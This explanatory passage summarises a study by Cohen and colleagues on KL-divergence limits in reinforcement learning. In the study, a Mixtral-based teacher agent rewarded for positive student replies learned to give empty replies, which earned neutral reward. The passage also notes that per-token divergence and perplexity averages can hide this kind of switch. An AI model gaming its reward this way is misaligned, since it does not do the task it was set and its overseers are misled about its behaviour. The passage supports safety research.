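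Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a simulated student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token transcript. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the agent did this less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

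The agent used most of its allowed divergence from Mixtral in the first few replies. Once it had gone silent, Mixtral gave high probability to further empty replies, so each one added almost no divergence. Lengthening the conversation lowered the average divergence per token but did not make empty replies less frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total divergence. Perplexity is also averaged over tokens, so a long conversation would weaken any sign of the switch to empty replies.

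The experiment supports the claim that a small budget can allow a lasting change in behavior. It doesn't test whether the highest-reward behaviors are usually simple. The ideal predictor in the theorem also can't be computed, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure they describe.

They also describe a base model for which closeness would be a safeguard. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-credible hypothesis assigns to it. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the credible hypotheses include the true one, the model never gives an action a higher probability than the people it imitates have of taking it. A system within 10 nats of the model is then also within 10 nats of those people, and can't do anything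 they would never do. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a model, and a system trained this way would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.
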